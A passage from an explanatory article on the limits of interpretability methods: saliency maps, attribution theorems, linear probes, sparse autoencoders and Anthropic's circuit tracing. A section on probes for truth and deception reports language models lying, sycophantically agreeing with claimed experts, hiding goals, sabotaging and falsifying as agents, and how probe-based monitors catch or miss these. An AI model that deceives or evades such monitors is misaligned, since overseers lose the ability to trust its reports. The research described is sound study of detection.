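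Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map should look different for a trained network than for a random one. In one task, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the espresso. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures when the network was random, but only the espresso after training. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a method whose maps don't depend on the network can't explain it, but they doubt that the test can show which of the methods that pass is better.

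Their result shows that Guided Backpropagation can reveal some of what a network has learned to filter out, but not that it can separate two classes the same network recognizes. The result doesn't contradict the findings about early layers, because training on the new task may have changed those layers too.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise does extremely well on the test, because a method that drew a new random pattern every time would always give very different maps for the trained and random networks. The test therefore favors noisy methods such as the plain gradient.

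They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the final layers are randomized, because the earlier layers still work. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size. By their formula, with random weights, the weaker group would contribute more to a neuron's positive output at most about 3% of the time. The parts of the image that produce the strongest activations therefore tend to stay important. In some networks, activations can also bypass a layer, so randomizing that layer changes the output only slightly.

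Binder and colleagues developed these arguments to explain why the random-network test conflicts with another test, which they ran on 1,000 photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies, one at a time, and measured how quickly the network's score for its answer fell. Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the opposite of what you would expect from the random-network test. They conclude that researchers should use the random-network test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the plus and minus signs.

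These objections show that failing the test doesn't make a method useless, but they don't explain why Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for different classes, a result Nie and colleagues also found in a trained network. A method that highlights the most prominent object could do well on the blurring test if that object is the cat the network recognized. But it wouldn't help much if the photograph also contained a dog and someone wanted to know which animal led to the answer.

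### The limits of SHAP and Integrated Gradients

A map can depend on the network and still fail to answer a particular question about it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties that many researchers consider strengths:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the average output for the baseline.
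- Linearity: if a network just adds up separate effects of its inputs, the score for each input depends only on that input's own effect.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a network's output would behave if one input changed within a certain range. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. The theorem makes two assumptions:

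1. The input can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range in question. A plain black image usually meets this condition.
2. The possible networks include ones that behave in any way of interest inside that range and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If the choice is between "rise" and "fall", the result is:

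guaranteed chance of being right when the answer is "rise" + guaranteed chance when it is "fall" ≤ 100%

A coin toss already achieves 50% for each. Always answering "rise" gives 100% and 0%.

To illustrate the main idea of the proof, suppose two networks each take one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.8. The first network's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 at the actual value and is still rising there. The second's rises from 0 to 0.6, then falls, passing through 0.4 at the actual value. Completeness requires a score of 0.4 for both, so the score can't show whether the output is rising or falling at the actual value.

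The theorem is about guarantees that cover every possible network, so these methods could still work well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

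People use the scores in ways the theorem doesn't support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took SHAP scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. But an input with a SHAP score of zero can still matter, as in the earlier toy network.

Narrower questions remain answerable. The plain gradient correctly shows whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change. If a network only adds up fixed amounts for its inputs, most methods describe it correctly. For other networks, someone can try the change and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how often n random tries would detect that an input matters:

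chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here, δ is how far the input may change, ε is the smallest effect that counts, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five tries would detect the effect of one pixel about 92% of the time. The number of tries needed grows quickly if several pixels have to change together. For ten pixels, detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 tries.

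### Searching for an unknown cue

Engineers often hope that saliency maps will reveal spurious cues, which help a network on its training data but have no real connection to the task. For example, one network that detected hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted such cues to test whether saliency maps can reveal them (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

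In one experiment, networks estimated age from X-rays of hands. The researchers added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one age group. They then checked each network directly by adding the cue to other X-rays. If this switched the network's answer to that age group more than 85% of the time, they counted the network as relying on the cue. In normal networks, the answer switched less than 10% of the time.

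The researchers tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. When they knew the cue and used images that contained it, the maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blurred background. When the images didn't contain the cue, the maps couldn't reliably distinguish the networks that relied on it from the normal ones. In an accompanying study, participants who weren't warned about the cue didn't find it with the maps either.

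A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, just as LIME couldn't find the effect of C in a message that didn't contain it. Even when the tag was present, the maps sometimes highlighted it for networks that didn't use it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, and adding or removing the tag is a better test of whether the network relies on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when nobody knows the cue in advance. It reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some of them may help to find the cue.

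### Saliency maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these methods, but some now test the maps before relying on them. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a network that recognizes hand signs. Its developers blurred the pixels of 200 test images in order of their Grad-CAM scores. The probability the network gave its original answer averaged 0.081 over the whole process, compared with 0.211 when they blurred pixels in random order. When they randomized the network's final layers, the maps became almost uniform.

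The results show that the highlighted region matters much more than a random region, but not exactly which parts of the image the network relies on. They therefore don't fully support the developers' conclusion that the highlighted region is the evidence the network uses. The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the background, while a variant called Grad-CAM++ marked only the fingers, yet both did clearly better than the random order.

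The random-network test remains common, but its results depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a similarity score of 0.963 after the network's weights were randomized, a clear failure by that measure, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as only one of several checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a map can pass and still be useless for a particular task.

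Other tests also have weaknesses. Many researchers check whether a map falls on the object in the photograph, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that this penalizes a faithful map if the network relies on the background. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger networks don't reliably do better on this kind of test. Other tests cover or blur parts of an image, and their results depend on the size of the parts and what replaces them, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans.

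Researchers also disagree about what some of these maps show. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps like those from Guided Backpropagation represent the input information a network used, and that readers shouldn't treat them as scores of each pixel's importance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found apparent responses to social emotions. The paper recommends comparing any finding about a trained network with the result for a random one, but warns that this won't solve the deeper problem that very different maps can fit the same behavior equally well. People can exploit this to change a map without changing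 the network's answer. Random networks have also produced convincing results for other kinds of explanation, including linear probes.

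## What does a successful linear probe show?

Researchers have used linear probes to read many things off a network's activations, including grammar, the locations of cities, the position in a board game and whether a language model is lying. A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show that the network has the concept being probed and relies on it.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for tense, researchers collect sentences and label each one as past or present. They run the network on every sentence and record the activations at one layer, without changing the network's weights. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns the activations into a probability:

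P(past tense) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here, h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one per activation) and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability the probe gives to the correct labels. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences they held back from training. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers speak of a "tense direction" or a "truth direction".

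Suppose someone trains a probe to read A from the toy network's three neurons, using ordinary data, in which D always equals A. A probe with w = (10, 0, 0) and b = −5 uses only the D neuron. It gives a probability of 99.3% when A is on and 0.7% when A is off, so it is right every time, even though the network never uses A.

People tend to draw three conclusions from a result like this:

- The property can be decoded, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations.
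- The network represents the property as such, and not just something correlated with it.
- The network uses the property to produce its output.

For A, only the first is true, and only on ordinary data. Across all eight possible inputs, the probe would be right about A only half the time. For D, all three are true. Yet A and D have the same labels on ordinary data, so training would produce the same weights for both, and nobody could tell the two probes apart on that data.

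### Random labels as a control

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how easily this happens. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the language model ELMo to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. Random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

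| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real task, but the largest could memorize almost any set of labels. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random labels.

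Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticizes this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. Selectivity therefore shows how much a probe could have memorized, but not how much of its accuracy on the real task came from memorizing.

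### Probes on random networks

Researchers can also run the random-network test on probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe on a version of the language model BERT whose weights were completely random. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the probe predicted whether each sentence was positive or negative better than chance. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can still pick up traces of words such as "awful".

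The researchers then compared the trained BERT with 100 randomly reset copies on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the reset copies, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. A larger sample might have revealed a difference. When they repeated the experiment with parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the reset copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

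A third experiment gave a more favorable result. The researchers probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of places. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word when it enters the network, and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After the last random layer, this fell to about 38%. The final trained layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so they did contribute something. But comparing them only with guessing would have overstated their contribution by including geographic information already in the embeddings.

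The probes still show that part-of-speech information can be decoded, although much of it was already in the words. The paper warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test contain no information about parts of speech.

### Properties a network doesn't need

Even when training does put information into a network, that information may not help with the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example and couldn't help with the task.

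Probes still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in one type of network trained on data where tense did not vary. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses, and guessing would give 50%. Much of the probes' accuracy came from word embeddings that the researchers had taken from an earlier model. When they started with random embeddings, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was nearly the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

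The sorting by tense was automatic and agreed with a standard set of labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers trained a network to check whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was noise, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity encode irrelevant information.

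### Removing a property

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property and then erased the direction it relied on. For a probe with a single direction w, the formula is:

new h = h − (w·h ÷ w·w) × w

They trained a new probe on what was left, erased its directions too, and repeated this until a probe could barely beat always guessing the most common label. Erasing anything may damage a network, so they also erased the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

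| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
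| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase from BERT's internal representations 85% of the time, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties they tested, they found essentially no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance. Six properties are too few to establish this in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that BERT can contain information that its later steps don't use.

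The evidence is stronger in some rows than in others. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random erasure was almost as destructive, so that result is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The result for detailed parts of speech is much clearer. The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on BERT being able to see the word it has to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random erasure. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

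This method can still lead researchers to the wrong property. In the toy network, erasing the direction that predicts A means setting the D neuron to zero, which gives the wrong output whenever D is on and C is off. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses A. Elazar and colleagues also check whether the network recovers when they restore the erased property and retrain the network's last step. The toy network would recover completely, because A works as well as D on ordinary data. A researcher could detect the mistake only by testing inputs on which A and D differ.

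### The Othello board

The best-known success for probes comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million random games, given only as lists of moves such as "E3", without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

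Li and colleagues then tested whether the network keeps track of the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error of the same probes on a random network. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error of 1.7%, but never got below 25% on a random network. The board could clearly be decoded from the trained network, but it apparently wasn't represented in a simple form.

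*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the labels had limited the accuracy of linear probes. Relabeling the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, raised the accuracy from about 75% to 99.5%.

The relabeling works because a disc's color depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. The disc is black if both are true or neither is. No weighted sum of these two facts can reproduce this rule, just as no weighted sum of D and C can reproduce the toy network's output. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two facts, so Li and colleagues could recover the colors even though the network represents ownership.

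Both teams also tested whether the network uses the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the activations, which should flip an opponent's disc there. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Together with the random-network comparison, this result supports all three conclusions about "mine" and "yours".

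Even so, the board is only part of the mechanism. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

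Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding to seven language models. But Othello is an unusually favorable case, because researchers can compute the correct board for any list of moves and know which moves are legal on each altered board. Nobody has an equally precise standard for what a language model represents as true.

### Probes for truth and deception

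A probe that recognizes false statements might work as a lie detector for language models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, with more than 90% accuracy in the best cases. When they erased the direction one probe had found, another probe could find a new one. They found between 20 and almost 100 such directions, depending on the model, so no single direction can be called the model's representation of deception.

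Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds, including empirical facts, logic and fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement.

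Other researchers found similar gaps:

- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transfer between different sets of general-knowledge questions, but often fail on other tasks.
- *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the instructions given to the model while collecting training data account for 70.6% of the variation in performance.
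- von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.
- Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that probes could detect lies that models told on instruction, but did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

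One possible reason is that a probe's training data may not determine what it measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model receives a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, like A and D in ordinary data. A probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. With rivals the two are opposites, so:

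AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

At the final layer of a model trained to play this game, such a probe scored 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals, so it was almost perfectly backward. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. An auditor who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had lost it.

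That second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the better mix of labels may not explain all the improvement. The prompt also contained the secret value, and the probe may just have read a copy of it. The experiment still shows that a failed truth probe is poor evidence that the truth is missing from the activations.

Broader training data can help. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying they studied, and it did well on all of them, but they warn that it could still miss a new kind of lie.

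### Good detectors that explain little

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest recent case for probes. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a falsehood. Most of these falsehoods contradict something established earlier in the conversation. To monitor an AI agent, the researchers insert a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In simulated sabotage, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

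In another test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the honest denial from the lie, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes also work in a setting where Cooney's failed.

These probes are nonlinear. The most powerful is a small neural network that reads several layers and many words at once, so it has far more capacity than a linear probe to learn the task on its own. That capacity helps with detection, but anyone who wants to know how the model represents a lie now has a second network to explain. Hollinsworth and colleagues claim only to detect statements that a model believes are false, not deceptive intent or misleading truths.

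A probe can detect a lie without reading the activations of the model that produced it. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of Google's Gemini working as an agent to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe detected falsification by Gemini with an AUROC of 0.979, but it couldn't show how Gemini came to falsify anything because it had no access to Gemini's activations.

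The same experiment shows why AUROC can make a detector sound better than it is. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases when its threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless turns by mistake, but only 18.9% when that rate was limited to 1%.

The direction a probe finds can also be good for reading a property but poor for changing it. Researchers "steer" a model by adding a direction to its activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds, in three families of models, that the best direction for reading a concept is not the best one for steering. A probe gains accuracy from anything correlated with its label, whether or not later layers respond to it.

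*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests this by restricting probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned was therefore predictive but had little effect on the model.

The truth probes show a similar split between detection and steering. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along the direction that worked for all the kinds of truth they studied, the model became slightly worse at favoring correct answers over incorrect ones. Most of the narrower directions made it slightly better. A monitor could still use the general direction, because monitoring only requires separating true statements from false ones.

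A company that uses such a monitor can fairly tell an auditor that a flagged transcript resembles the lies in the probe's training data. To claim that the model believed its answer was false, the company needs evidence beyond the probe's accuracy, such as tests on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ.

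## Does a simplified replacement for a network compute what the network computes?

A linear probe reads one property from a network's activations, while a replacement model is meant to reproduce the activations themselves, or the steps between them, in a form that people can read. Findings about the replacement are true of the network only if the two work in the same way, and matching outputs don't guarantee that.

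### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations, h, and works in two steps:

f = φ(W_in × h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out × f + b_out

The first step computes f, which has one number for each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary. The function φ sets most of these numbers to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The second step adds up the active features' directions to get ĥ, an approximation of h. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, h has 768 numbers. One autoencoder tested in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) represents them with 24,576 features.

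Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this sum small:

squared difference between h and ĥ + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse approximation. Some autoencoders have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

The toy network's three neurons have an exact sparse autoencoder:

- "D without C" feature = D neuron − Both neuron, with direction (1, 0, 0)
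- "C without D" feature = C neuron − Both neuron, with direction (0, 1, 0)
- "D and C" feature = Both neuron, with direction (1, 1, 1)

When D and C are both on, all three neurons are active, but only the third feature is active. An explanation based on the autoencoder would therefore list one item instead of three. For a real network, researchers list the active features and label each one, usually by having a language model summarize the texts that activate it.

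Real autoencoders also leave an error, h − ĥ. If researchers replace h with ĥ, the network's predictions get worse. If they add the error back, the network runs exactly as before, but the error remains unexplained.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder approximates a step of the computation. Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each word separately. A transcoder uses the same two equations as an autoencoder, but h is now the input to an MLP, and ĥ approximates the MLP's output.

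The two-neuron network in the first section, which adds "D without C" to "C without D", would be a perfect transcoder for the toy network as long as every input is on or off. It is also sparser. When D and C are both on, the toy network has three active neurons, two of which raise the output while the third cancels them. The transcoder has no active features, so you couldn't learn about the cancellation from a list of them.

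If every training input were either on or off, the transcoder's error would always be zero, so training could not reveal any difference between it and the toy network. But if D is 0.5 and C is 0.4, the toy network outputs 0.9 and the transcoder outputs 0.1.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing

The fullest attempt to explain a language model with transcoders comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

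ŷ at layer 3 = contributions from features at layer 1 + layer 2 + layer 3

The researchers trained transcoders on a small model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token (a word or part of one), and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

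Ameisen and colleagues then ran the small model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs, which lets small errors in one layer feed into the next. Its most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so including easier ones would probably have raised the figure.

To explain a particular answer, they therefore build a corrected version for that prompt alone:

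1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder.
3. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier word, at their recorded values. Do the same for the factors that rescale the activations.
4. Add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant.

The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original. Its parts form an attribution graph, in which the nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. Each arrow from one node to another has a strength:

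strength = activation of the first node × weight of its connection to the second

For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for outputting their first letters in the right positions, and those features in turn activate a feature for outputting "DAG".

A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This is selection in the mapmaker's sense. They measure what is lost with a completeness score, which would be 1 if the graph accounted for all the important nodes' inputs. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default setting gave a graph with 55 nodes, which scored 0.70. A graph with 27 nodes, which a person could take in more easily, scored 0.58.

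### Errors in the graph

The correction guarantees that the corrected version matches the original, so the perfect match is weak evidence that they work in the same way. Suppose a transcoder for the toy network has learned only the "D without C" feature. When C is on and D is off, the network outputs 1 but the transcoder outputs 0, so the correction adds 1. If someone then switches C off, the network's output falls to 0, but the corrected version still outputs 1 because the correction is constant.

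Ameisen and colleagues made a similar comparison by changing activations in both the original and the corrected version. One layer later, the effects were reasonably alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. In another test, they switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned to each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are useful for suggesting which features affect which, but less reliable for predicting how much.

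The graph does at least include the errors, so readers can see which parts it leaves unexplained. But errors can make up most of the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a garbled request for malicious software, it refused. Almost all the nodes for the garbled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

Other omissions are harder to notice. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between words, but not why. When Haiku correctly chose B in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced this to a feature for text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year. Attention may also explain why "National" has so little influence in the graph for "DAG".

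A graph normally leaves out inactive features too. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question mentions someone well known. If the model then invents an answer, the main reason may be that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph won't show them unless a researcher thought to add them.

Even the features that do appear may not match the concepts people expect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. They often group related features by hand to make the graphs readable, and acknowledge that this probably loses information.

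The cross-layer design can introduce errors of its own. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, showed a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism.

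Ameisen and colleagues therefore use the graphs to form hypotheses, which they check by changing features in the original model. Two months later, Anthropic released the method for anyone to use. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

### Familiar brackets and new ones

An explanation of a model is most valuable for predicting what the model will do in untested situations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified models can do this. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the right closing bracket in strings such as "([]{})". The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

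The transformers had two attention layers, and their method resembled one a person might write. The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second layer.

In an attention layer, each position has a list of numbers called a query, which the layer compares with the "key" of each earlier position. A better match gives that position a larger share of the attention. The researchers simplified this in three ways:

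- Projection: keep only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
- Clustering: sort the queries and keys into groups and replace each one with its group's average.
- One-hot attention: give all the attention to the best match. Shares of 70%, 20% and 10% become 100%, 0% and 0%.

On new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the model simplified by projection made the same prediction as the original almost every time, even with as few as four directions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, as did the model simplified by clustering.

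One-hot attention matched the original well on unfamiliar patterns, but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original got about 75% of those strings right, and the one-hot version did slightly better. An inspector who relied on the one-hot version would therefore have overestimated the network's ability to handle deeper nesting. Relying on projection would instead have led them to underestimate how well it handles new patterns.

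This is partly because the projection kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Coarse information is often enough for easy strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar strings when fitting the simplification might help. They add that such methods may still lose important information that the network represents only weakly.

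A similar gap appeared in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of computer code. The simplified versions matched the originals better on Java, the language used in training, than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. In the worst case, simplifying a single attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and 61% in a language not used in training. Agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

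These models were small, and none of the simplifications was a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. But researchers also fit sparse autoencoders and transcoders to a collection of texts, so good agreement on similar texts leaves the same question open. Ameisen and colleagues try to reduce the risk by training on varied text and matching the activations at every layer, not just the final output, but they say neither step guarantees the same mechanism.

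### Features in networks with random weights

A replacement model can also yield readable features when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of each model with random weights.

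A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. Each description was scored by marking words in example texts and asking the language model which markings fitted the description. Descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

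As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model but replaced the numbers that represent each word with new random ones every time the word appeared. The scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the readable features in random networks come from traces of individual words, which also helped the probes on those networks. For example, an autoencoder can learn a feature for "bank", and the description "the word 'bank'" will be correct.

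The trained networks' features did differ, but the usual scores missed it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

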